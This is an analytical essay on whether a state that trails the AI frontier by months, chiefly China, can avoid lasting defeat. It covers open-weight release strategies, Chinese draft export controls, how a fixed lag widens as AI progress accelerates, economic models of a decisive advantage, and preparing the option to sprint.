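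Releasing open-weight models has won China many users, but it has not visibly slowed the leaders' investment. Customers still pay for models that are a few months ahead, at least for their hardest work.

### Moves back to closed models

As a company's models improve, it has more to lose from releasing them openly, because it could charge more for them. Meta was once the best-known American advocate of open models, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in their favour in 2024. Epoch AI reports that by April 2026 Meta was moving towards closed release, with a promise to offer open versions "eventually".

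Alibaba launched three closed models that spring. Digital Today quotes Qwen researcher Zheng Chujie as saying that building the best flagship model was always the top priority and releasing smaller, less competitive models wasn't urgent. Alibaba later kept Qwen3.7-Max closed while less capable Qwen models stayed open, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. Alibaba returned to openness in July, when it considered its flagship second only to Anthropic's Fable 5, so catching up does not always lead a company to close its models. Baidu has moved in the opposite direction with ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

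MiniMax has compromised by letting individuals use its models for free but requiring cloud companies that make money from them to pay it a share. A follower that earns more from its models puts less pressure on the leader. In the worked example, a fee of $1 per claim would raise the open model's price to $3 and the most the leader could charge to $6.

### China's draft export controls

Beijing may also limit what its companies give away. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers running restricted models on servers abroad, but not foreign customers' use of them through apps, websites or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

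According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣智慧, 2026), the restrictions cover models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter threshold. The open versions of the first two are exempt because they are already public, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed and so is not exempt. The exemption gives companies another reason to release their models openly.

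Companies now have to register certain technology transfers before making them. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. The quick approval suggests that Beijing still wants Chinese models to spread, but registration could also let it stop a particular release. In July, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. Beijing could keep allowing open releases of models that trail the frontier but block the release of one as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos.

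## What a lag of months means when progress speeds up

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the frontier by seven months on average. Whether a state can accept this lag depends on how much AI improves in seven months. If progress speeds up, a follower still seven months behind faces a much stronger rival, and a chart of the lag would not show the wider gap in capability.

### The arithmetic of a constant lag

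Researchers often express progress in effective compute, the amount of computing a developer would need to produce an equally good model with a fixed set of older methods. A laboratory can double its effective compute by using twice as many chips, or by finding a method that needs half as much computing for the same result. If effective compute doubles every D months and the follower is L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

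2^(L/D)

| Time for effective compute to double | Gap with a 4-month lag | Gap with a 7-month lag | Gap with a 9-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 2.2 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 11 times | 23 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times | 512 times |

These doubling times are illustrations, but the six-month row is close to recent experience. *Rosetta Stone* estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, which amounts to a doubling every 4.6 months even if nobody adds chips. At that rate, a seven-month lag is a factor of 2.8. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains, which would raise that factor to 3.8.

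The table shows how quickly the technical gap can grow, but it doesn't measure how much damage that gap would do. A leader with 128 times the effective compute is not 128 times as powerful. Each doubling tends to bring a smaller improvement in how well a model predicts text, and nobody knows how to convert effective compute into economic output or military strength.

To keep the gap at 2.2, the follower would have to shorten its lag in step with the doubling time. With a doubling every month, the lag would have to fall from seven months to about five weeks. That is less than the three months Epoch AI thinks a follower needs just to train its own version of a model it already understands.

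A milder version of this has already happened with the length of tasks that AI models can complete, which METR measures by how long a person would take. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post, reports that this length used to double every seven months, but doubled about every three and a half among models from 2024 and 2025. A follower seven months behind could once complete tasks half as long as the leader's, but at the faster pace it can complete tasks only about a quarter as long.

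### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

In a takeoff, the doubling time might keep shrinking. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, but it also lets a laboratory run more or better AI researchers on the same chips. In models Davidson describes, the result depends on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency, r is above 1 and progress accelerates without any new chips, whereas progress fizzles out if r is below 1. In Davidson's chart of the possibilities, the accelerating cases rise steeply within five to eight months after AI takes over the research.

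Suppose r is 1.5 and AI already does all the research. In a simple model of this kind, each doubling takes about 21 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, the eighth takes about five weeks, and all eight together take about two years. A follower that stays seven months behind on the same path starts with a gap of about 2.3-fold. When the leader completes its eighth doubling, the follower has completed only four, so the gap has grown to 16-fold.

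If r were 0.7, each doubling would take about 35 percent longer than the last, and the same lag would mean a smaller and smaller gap. Both examples assume that the follower has as many chips as the leader. With fewer chips, the follower would progress more slowly, and the lag would grow too.

Outsiders can't yet tell which example is more realistic. Companies probably estimate their efficiency gains while making their training runs larger, which inflates the measured gains from methods that work best at large scale. In Davidson's made-up example, a measured gain of 3.3 times falls to 2.5 times when run size is held constant. He guesses that the real correction is small and asks companies to publish the figures that would settle the question.

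### Copying at human speed

A follower could cope with faster progress if copying sped up as much as research did. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that copying would not keep up. He imagined a takeoff resembling the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a great power with a 30-year lead could have conquered the world in the industrial era, as the Germany of 1939 might have done against the armies of 1910. At 10 to 100 times the pace, 30 years of progress would take between about four months and three years, and leads of that length are common in technology.

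Such leads usually shrink as secrets leak, but Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to become only slightly faster, because people would still work in companies and governments and use much the same internet. Even with its spies, the Soviet Union needed four years to copy the American atomic bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machinery secret, but it was trying to guard a whole economy for decades, while an AI company has to guard one organisation for a few years. If AI did most of the research, fewer people would know the secrets, so a rival would have fewer to hire or bribe.

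Kokotajlo later withdrew a main step of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, so the leader is a year ahead. If the follower starts gaining ideas ten times as fast, the same 100 ideas give the leader a lead of only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 ideas that the follower lacks.

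How the lag changes therefore depends on how much of the progress is public. If every laboratory keeps all its discoveries to itself, the lag stays constant and the gap grows as in the table. If 90 percent of the leader's progress comes from discoveries open to everyone, its lead in ideas grows slightly, but its lead in months shrinks sharply. That is reassuring for a follower as long as the leading laboratories publish papers and sell their best models, but much less so if the acceleration comes from methods and models they keep to themselves.

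Even after the correction, Kokotajlo believed that the lead needed for domination shrinks as progress speeds up. He thought that a single company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to dominate.

Copying might speed up too. In an economy growing a hundred times as fast, goods would cross borders and reach customers sooner. An engineer who has the finished product also has clues that its inventor lacked, so AI that speeds up invention should speed up imitation at least as much.

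That holds if both sides have similar AI. If only the leader has it, foreign engineers take its products apart at the usual pace, and the products are obsolete by the time they finish. A fast follower would be in between, because its own AI would copy faster than people can but more slowly than the leader's AI invents. Its AI would help less the further it had already fallen behind.

The follower might rent better AI from the leader and use it for copying. This is plausible if several leading companies are competing for customers, and much less so if one company or government controls the best model. The leader may also need firms it doesn't control, such as ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. ASML could refuse a poor offer and wait a few months for the second-placed state to make a better one. But that would help a follower on good terms with such suppliers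 more than China.

### Building on the leader's newest model

Parker Whitfill, who has written about the economics of recursive self-improvement in METR's *Notes*, questions whether self-improvement locks in a lead at all. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A follower that gets GPT-8 can use it to train GPT-9 without having done the research behind GPT-7 and GPT-8. It will have spent far less than OpenAI and might even take the lead.

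Whitfill is right that a model good at AI research is useful to whoever can run it. Self-improvement protects the leader only if the leader can stop others from using its newest model, or can use that model much better than they can. So his conclusion depends on how soon the follower gets the model, what the follower is allowed to do with it, and how many chips the follower has.

The same lag leaves a follower further behind when progress speeds up. Suppose OpenAI finishes GPT-8 in January and releases it in May. If each generation takes a year, the follower gets GPT-8 when OpenAI is only a third of the way to GPT-9. If each takes two months, OpenAI finishes GPT-10 in May, when the follower gets GPT-8. OpenAI might also keep GPT-8 to itself and sell only the drugs and software that GPT-8 designs.

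Even a leader that sold its best model could limit each customer's use, or train the model to refuse to help competitors. Whitfill doubts that a company could enforce such a ban. American companies forbid distillation and still counted tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, which partly supports him. But running a model as a full research staff takes far more use than collecting its answers for distillation, and would probably be harder to hide.

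The follower also needs chips to test the ideas its AI researchers produce and to train GPT-9. OpenAI also has GPT-8, and it has more chips. Under the formula discussed earlier, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's chips would advance at a tenth of the leader's pace once AI did all the research. The follower could start level with the leader and fall behind again within months.

Whitfill's argument is therefore strongest for a state that has plenty of chips and can steal each new model soon after the leader finishes it, and weak for a state that is short of chips and waits for public releases.

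### Signs of acceleration in 2026

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and the data seemed to show a sudden acceleration. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

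This doesn't mean AI is improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and had nearly the same loss, though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training, including the shift to reasoning models.

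Progress before the jump may also have been unusually slow. In a LessWrong post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the jump was catch-up, and the faster pace may not continue. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

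Two broader capability indexes stayed on trend and do not show the same break. On 5 December, METR hypothesized that this could be because models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

METR's assessment at Anthropic is better evidence about research itself, because METR staff spent eleven weeks there and saw internal data. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included.

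Suppose effective compute used to double every six months and sped up by the same factors. At twice the pace, a seven-month lag would leave the leader with 5 times the follower's effective compute, instead of 2.2 times. At three times the pace, compute would double every two months and the leader would have 11 times as much. A follower could have moved from the top row of the table to the middle one within about a year, even though its lag in months had not grown.

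METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli replies that Anthropic would also have given its faster researchers more compute for experiments, and that counting this compute separately brings AI's share below half. If AI caused most of the acceleration, a follower should get a similar boost once its own models are good enough, but if the extra compute did, a follower with few chips may never get it.

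According to METR, AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might. Progress was accelerating, but it was still well short of a takeoff.

### The conditions for failure

Following fails if all five of these conditions hold.

1. The gap becomes large. The lag divided by the doubling time gives the number of doublings between leader and follower, and this rises if progress speeds up or if the lag grows. The follower can measure it for released models, a few months late, but not for models the leader keeps to itself. Published loss data would help, but Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely share it.

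2. The follower can't shorten its lag to compensate, because it has lost access to the leader's newest models and methods or lacks the chips to use them. It can see much of this coming. Governments publish export rules, and the follower can count its own chips. It may not notice at first when a company quietly stops releasing its best model.

3. The gap stays open. If r is below 1, research slows down and the follower has time to catch up. This is hard to foresee even from inside a leading company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. As the title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, goes on to warn, these capabilities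 are also getting harder to measure.

4. The leader can do lasting harm before the follower catches up. That could mean disabling its weapons or, as in RAND's simulations, pulling permanently ahead in economic growth. The follower would probably see new robot factories or missile defences. It might not see a new way to break codes, since American companies and officials kept the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 secret for months.

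5. The follower can't switch to full-scale development in time. It can check its chips, electricity and staff years ahead, but it can't know when it will need them.

If any one of these conditions is false, the follower can avoid lasting defeat. But the conditions tend to occur together. The faster AI improves AI research, the more a leader gains by keeping its best model for its own use, which makes copying harder and hides the growing gap. A follower can therefore know much less about the leader's speed than about its own preparations.

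## An economic model of when a temporary lead becomes permanent

A leader in AI could leave a follower behind for good without attacking it. If better AI made the leader's economy grow faster, and the extra income paid for still better AI, the gap could keep widening even as the follower kept copying the leader's AI. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the informal argument. Economies that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. But once AI can do people's work, an economy can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output, so its growth may speed up as it gets larger. The biggest economy would then grow fastest and could end up with nearly all the world's output.

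Sytsma's RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) puts arguments of this kind into equations. A decisive economic advantage is a self-reinforcing lead in which the gap in productivity and income widens until, barring a large outside shock, the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. Unlike "decisive strategic advantage", the term refers only to economic strength.

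### Gaps in technology, deployment and hardware

The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower: how good their AI is (x), how much work they get from it (z), and how much hardware they have to run it (h). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. Zero means they are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, 4.6 means the leader has a hundred times as much, and a negative number means the follower is ahead.

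When investment responds quickly to productivity, the gap in income per person (y) is x + z. A leader that has AI twice as good and gets twice as much labour per person from using it has four times the follower's income per person. When investment responds slowly, the same leader starts with about 2.6 times the follower's income per person and approaches four times as it builds up capital.

The leader begins with a head start lasting between three months and two years. After that fades, and as long as there is enough hardware, the gaps change as follows:

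yearly change in x = a × x + β × z

yearly change in z = b × z + ρ × x

yearly change in h = c × h + μ × y

The self-feedbacks a, b and c measure how each gap affects its own growth. If a is negative, copying shrinks the technology gap, and a value of −0.14 would halve it in about five years. If a is positive, better AI helps the leader build better AI faster than the follower can copy it. Sytsma assumes b and c are always negative, because followers imitate successful uses of AI and build their own data centres.

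The other parameters measure how one gap affects another. Widely used systems produce data and experience that improve them (β). Better AI is cheaper and more reliable, so more people use it (ρ), and a richer economy can buy more chips (μ).

### When a gap closes by itself

With plenty of hardware and quick investment, the gaps close if two conditions hold:

a + b < 0

a × b > β × ρ

Suppose the deployment gap stayed at 1. Learning would widen the technology gap until it reached β divided by the size of a, where copying balances learning. That technology gap could support a deployment gap of (β × ρ) / (a × b). The original deployment gap shrinks if this value is less than 1 and grows if it is more than 1.

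In Sytsma's "scaling wall" scenario, AI stops improving much and know-how spreads quickly. Both a and b are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The self-feedbacks multiply to 0.0625 and the links to 0.005, so a deployment gap of 1 could support a gap of only 0.08. The leader's advantage halves about every four years.

In the "development flywheel" scenario, a and b are both −0.2, so copying is still fairly quick and AI does not speed up its own development. But β and ρ are both 0.9. Because 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 is far below 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the gap widens without any intelligence explosion. The leader gets ahead because people use its AI more, which improves it and attracts still more use.

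A hardware shortage slows this loop, because a leader learns only from the systems it can actually run. The second condition then becomes

a × (c + μ) > β × μ

The leader can still pull ahead if its extra income pays for hardware quickly enough. Sytsma calls this the hardware moat. The table applies both tests to three scenarios.

| Scenario | With plenty of hardware | With scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
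| Scaling wall | 0.0625 > 0.005, so the gap closes | 0.06 > 0.0005, so it closes |
| Development flywheel | 0.04 < 0.81, so it widens | 0.02 < 0.09, so it widens |
| Stable gap | 0.0225 < 0.08, so it widens | 0.015 > 0.01, so it closes |

In the flywheel scenario, the hardware shortage slows the growth of the gaps (measured as logarithms), so that they double about every four and a half years instead of about every year. In the "stable gap" scenario, the shortage stops the leader from pulling away, but the gap still takes about 30 years to halve.

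### Four thousand simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these feedbacks, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time. The gaps closed in about 20 percent of the runs. In about half, the leader's income per person reached at least a hundred times the follower's.

If two states start with equal income per person, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to be a hundred times richer per person after 20 years. With equal populations, a tenth of the leader's output, spent on hardware, would then be ten times the follower's entire output. A follower with four times as many people would still have only a twenty-fifth of the leader's total output.

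In the remaining runs, more than a quarter of the total, the gap was growing but did not reach a hundredfold. Sytsma counts these as decisive advantages too, although the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. A follower would have a long time to respond to a gap that small.

Technology reinforced itself (a positive *a*) in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Hardware moats accounted for 80 runs and the development flywheel for only two, because a growing flywheel usually runs short of hardware. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about ten years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

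The length of the head start had little effect on whether the gap closed. With quick investment, the share of gaps that closed stayed near 20 percent when the head start was extended from three months to two years, while the share of hundredfold gaps rose from 46 to 62 percent. The feedbacks determine whether a lead grows, and the head start mainly affects how much it has grown by year 20.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

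Sytsma drew *a* from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely. In this model, any positive *a* makes the gap widen, and five-eighths of the range is positive, so the choice of range itself made most runs explosive.

About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws should have had a positive a, and 1,942 of those, or roughly 78 percent, reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, which is about 5 percent. The 5 percent figure applies if you are sure that copying would outpace self-improvement, and the 78 percent figure applies if you are sure of the opposite. The overall result of "about half" comes from mixing the two groups in proportions that Sytsma chose.

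The top of the range also seems to rest on a mistake. Sytsma assumes that software progress doubles every six months, that automated research makes it four times as fast, and that an eighth of the extra speed becomes a lasting advantage in technology. This comes to about 0.5 per year, but that is a fixed amount added to the gap each year, whereas *a* is multiplied by the current gap.

If copying shrank the gap at a rate of 0.2, a fixed yearly addition of 0.5 would eventually leave the leader about twelve times ahead, and the gap would stop there. But if a were 0.5, a leader that started with technology twice as good would after ten years be ahead by a factor 45 digits long, which is impossible in a real economy. Sytsma acknowledges that if copying became more effective as the gap grew, the gap would level off at some very large size.

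*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates that for AI progress to accelerate without more people or chips, each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15 percent. The paper roughly estimates that each point has raised it by 9 percent since coding agents appeared, so the feedback from better AI to faster research is about 60 percent as strong as it would need to be.

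The feedback is getting stronger, though. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Their estimate also depends on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which may be too high or too low. But the estimate concerns progress by AI developers in general. The threshold for a to be positive is higher, because the leader's self-improvement would also have to outweigh the know-how that leaks to the follower.

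### Work that AI cannot replace

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, that its owners keep control of it, and that better AI raises output across the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues instead consider a case in which AI becomes very good at improving algorithms but advances more slowly at other work. The leader's AI research could then accelerate without its income growing any faster.

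*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites Jones and Tonetti's finding that automation leads to explosive growth only if it removes every "weak link" in production. The paper argues that the last weak link will be people checking what AI has done. If 1 percent of all work has to remain human, and every unit of output needs the same amount of that work, output per person can rise at most a hundredfold. The leader could then reach Sytsma's hundredfold gap only by automating everything else while the follower automated nothing.

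Sytsma's appendix considers the case where AI can only imperfectly replace human workers, and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible. But while people do most of the work, using more AI adds less to income, so the gap would develop differently.

The model also leaves out trade and other countries. Forethought points out that if the United States has a quarter of world output, the rest of the world could form a trading bloc three times its size and grow faster. To outgrow everyone else, the leader would first need more than half of world output. This is possible, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent.

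Forethought considers spillover the stronger objection. The owner of the best AI would still want to use factories and workers in other countries. For example, American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, which would bring the new technology to Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. The most likely way this could happen is that the United States and its allies extend their chip controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. Trade and spillover therefore protect a follower like Germany better than they protect China.

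### Trying to slow the leader

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips, its supply chains and its ability to turn income into hardware. "Ecosystem containment" tries to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI. For runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap by year 20, the table shows how often each strategy prevented it.

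| Measures begun at a fivefold gap | Self-reinforcing technology | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial worked better in every case when it began earlier. But the right-hand column covers only about 80 runs. Many of the gaps in those runs would not have been decisive under Sytsma's definition, because the follower could still prevent the worst outcome after falling far behind.

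The success rate against self-reinforcing technology is low partly because the measures Sytsma chose to test are small. Strong denial lowers *a* by 0.06, which brings a positive value below zero only if it started below 0.06, as about an eighth of the positive range does. A measure that lowered *a* by 0.3 would succeed much more often, though Sytsma gives no evidence that any government could achieve it.

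Denial is also an odd policy for a follower, since China cannot stop American companies from buying chips. Sytsma also assumes that the measures stay fully effective until year 20. But *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), which covers efforts to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading, concludes that such controls can weaken even when policy stays the same and may only delay that spread.

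A fast follower would more naturally respond by spending more on its own chips, researchers and training runs, which Sytsma did not test. A lower value of a could represent faster copying as well as a slower leader, but the equations have no separate term for the follower's own research, so they can't show what a given budget would buy.

Gan's model does have such a term, though spillover initially provides 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would take 4.4 months instead of 12 to catch a leader that had stopped. This suggests that catch-up spending could help a great deal, at least for a state that can get the chips. A leader that kept going would be much harder to catch.

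### A follower that uses AI more widely

In the cases Sytsma plots, the leader is ahead in both technology and deployment. A follower that concentrates on using AI hopes to lead in deployment, which would make z negative. In a shorter article, Sytsma suggests that China's record of building and deploying at scale could give it an advantage that doesn't depend on frontier models.

The first equation shows how this might work, here with illustrative numbers that are not from Sytsma. Suppose the leader's AI is about 1.5 times as good (x = 0.4), but the follower gets about 1.65 times as much labour from using AI (z = −0.5). If β is 0.3, the follower's wider use takes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 off the technology gap each year.

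| Technology's self-feedback (a) | Yearly change in x if both deploy equally | Yearly change in x if the follower deploys more |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.2 | +0.08 | −0.07 |
| 0.5 | +0.20 | +0.05 |

Wide deployment closes the gap almost three times as fast when copying outpaces self-improvement. It turns a widening gap into a narrowing one when a is 0.2, but the follower still falls behind when a is 0.5.

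But the follower's lead in deployment would not last by itself. The leader's better AI encourages wider use, and the leader can imitate the follower's successful applications. With ρ at 0.3 and b at −0.2 in the second equation, the follower's deployment lead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.28 in the first year.

If a is −0.2, the follower still succeeds, taking the lead in technology after a little under four years and then staying ahead in both technology and deployment. But if it had started with 1.35 times the leader's deployment instead of 1.65 times, the leader would have overtaken it in deployment after about three years and kept both leads. With these settings, the side with the higher income at the start wins, because the richer side's total advantage grows.

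The case where a is 0.2 is more dangerous because the follower's strategy would seem to be working at first. The technology gap narrows from 0.40 to 0.35 over about 18 months, then widens again as the follower's deployment lead wears off.

Sytsma's equations also make wide deployment look easier than it is. They limit deployment only when the leader's lead in deployment exceeds its lead in hardware. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would therefore face no limit, however much AI it tried to run. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), a simulation of the American and Chinese economies, finds that the United States stays ahead while AI assists workers, but that China could narrow the gap, and might overtake, once AI works independently and output depends on the number and ability of AI agents. This finding has a similar problem, because running more agents takes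 more chips, which China lacks.

It is also uncertain whether China is ahead in deployment. China is well behind the United States in Ding's figures, and the newer adoption figures are hard to interpret. The value of β is even less certain, and Sytsma says there is no precedent from which to estimate it. Data from robots in car factories may help make better robots but do little for AI research. When foreign companies run a free Chinese model on their own computers, the laboratory that made it doesn't automatically receive data from its use.

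## Following while keeping the option to sprint

A follower that is unsure whether AGI will be decisive can insure itself by preparing for a sprint (full-scale development at the frontier) without starting one. Economists call this a real option, meaning the right but not the obligation to make an investment later. Mine owners hold a real option when they close a mine but keep pumping the water out, so that they can reopen it if the price of the metal rises. They pay a modest sum each year, called the premium, and pay for full production only if it becomes worthwhile. A follower's premium pays for spare capacity in chips, power and staff.

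A leading state can reason the same way. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) describes a RAND strategy called "Freedom of Action", under which the United States would spend money now to keep its options open because so much about the next phase of AI is unknown. The strategy includes "break-glass" plans for crises and better information about frontier AI at home and abroad.

### What the option is worth

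Let

- h be the chance that a decisive takeoff begins in a given year,
- s the amount by which preparation raises the chance of sprinting in time,
- q the chance that a timely sprint changes the outcome,
- V the loss if a rival gains a decisive lead, and
- K the cost of the sprint, which the state pays only if it sprints.

The state should then pay a yearly premium of up to

h × s × (q × V − K)

In the first row of the earlier worked example, q is 0.2, the stake is 400 percent of one year's GDP and racing costs 20 percent. A timely sprint is then worth 80 percent of GDP minus its cost of 20 percent, or 60 percent. If h is 5 percent and s is 0.5, the option is worth up to 1.5 percent of GDP a year. Racing at once would cost the full 20 percent, even if no takeoff ever came.

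The argument for the hedge depends on s. If preparation can't make the sprint start in time, s is zero and the option is worthless, however terrible defeat would be.

### A sprint that starts too late

Suppose a takeoff lasts 18 months, as in Gan's scenario. The follower has to recognise it, decide to sprint, assemble enough chips and power, and train its first large model. The table uses the shortest time in RAND's range for building a data centre (15 months) and Epoch AI's rough figure for training (three months). The other numbers are illustrative.

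| Step | Unprepared | Prepared | Prepared, but the leader hides its progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the takeoff | 4 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| Decide | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Assemble chips and power | 15 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Train the first model | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Total | 24 months | 10 months | 18 months |

The unprepared state finishes six months after the takeoff ends. The prepared state has its first model eight months before the takeoff ends, when the leader in Gan's scenario is not yet halfway up the scale. In the last column, the follower has paid for the same data centres but has no time left because it noticed too late. It would have done better to spend some of that money on monitoring the leader.

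The option to sprint is also worth less if the takeoff is slow. In a ten-year takeoff, even an unprepared state could build data centres and join in, so preparing early would provide only a head start. That could still matter, because measures against the leader worked better in RAND's simulations the earlier they began. But preparation helps most when the takeoff is long enough for a prepared state to respond and too short for an unprepared one.

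A follower that doubts it could ever sprint in time can instead prepare to withstand AI accidents. RAND's Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI accidents may become a normal part of life, so countries will compete on how much of AI's benefits remains after subtracting the damage. A country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could then pull ahead by coping better with accidents. This strategy doesn't depend on speed, but it assumes that the leader has not already used its AI to dominate everyone else.

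### What has to be ready

RAND estimates that a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years to build and a chip plant takes 2.5 to 6.5 years. The other times in this table are rough judgements.

| What the sprint needs | Time to create it | What the follower can do in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Chip plants | 2.5 to 6.5 years | Build them early or stock up on chips |
| Data centres with power | 1.25 to 5.5 years | Secure grid connections and use the buildings for ordinary work |
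| A team that has trained large models | Several years | Keep training models near the frontier |
| Secure facilities | A year or more | Build them to a high standard from the start |
| Legal power to pool companies' chips | Weeks to years | Pass the law and agree on compensation |
| Intelligence on the leader's progress | Years | Develop sources and train analysts |

Even the fastest chip plant would take longer to build than the 18-month takeoff, so a follower has to sprint with chips it already has or can still buy. Data centres are easier to improvise. The American company xAI reported building its Colossus centre in 122 days after others had quoted 24 months, according to BOND. But xAI started with a former factory, and it could buy Nvidia's chips, which China may not be able to do.

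Getting electricity is often the slowest part of a buildout. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026) finds that the time needed to get power matters more to investors than energy costs or tax incentives, because projects can get stuck waiting for permits and grid connections. A state could therefore shorten a future sprint fairly cheaply by connecting sites to the grid before it has chips for them.

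Idle chips are an expensive reserve because newer ones keep making them obsolete. A cheaper option is for the state to let companies use the chips for customers and take them over in an emergency. But a takeover would interrupt services that factories and hospitals rely on, so even a false alarm would do harm. Chips that companies installed to run models may also be too scattered or too poorly connected for one big training run.

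The follower's engineers need practice on the chips they would really use, so that they find the problems before a takeoff begins. Zhipu runs its models for customers on more than 100,000 Chinese AI chips. Its founder, Tang Jie, described scarce memory, slow connections between chips, immature software and documentation so poor that engineers often had to guess (凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026)).

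The skills needed to train models can fade too, so a state that wants the option to sprint should care whether its laboratories still practise every stage of training. Zhipu built three successive models in 2026 on one base model that it had finished training in January, which led investors to ask whether it could do only the later stages. Tang replied that this was a deliberate choice given limited data and compute, and that a larger base model was on the way (可, 2026, *智谱回应“只会后训练”质疑*).

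A follower needs secure facilities because sprinting would make it a target. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on a possible US government project, warns that American frontier laboratories are vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, and claims that China has almost certainly penetrated all of them. If so, China may have better intelligence on the leader than its public sources suggest. But the follower's laboratories could be just as vulnerable once the leader had reason to attack them.

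### Warning signs

A follower would want to know whether the leader's AI is doing most of its AI research, whether the doubling time of effective compute keeps shrinking, and whether the leader is keeping its best model for itself. It can estimate the doubling time from released models, but only months late. For the other two questions, it has to rely on what companies choose to publish, on outside assessments such as METR's, or on spies.

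Construction is easier to watch. Epoch AI tracks data centres by satellite and can get low-resolution images about every three days, though clouds sometimes block the view and sharp images are infrequent. But an acceleration from better algorithms can happen in buildings the leader already has.

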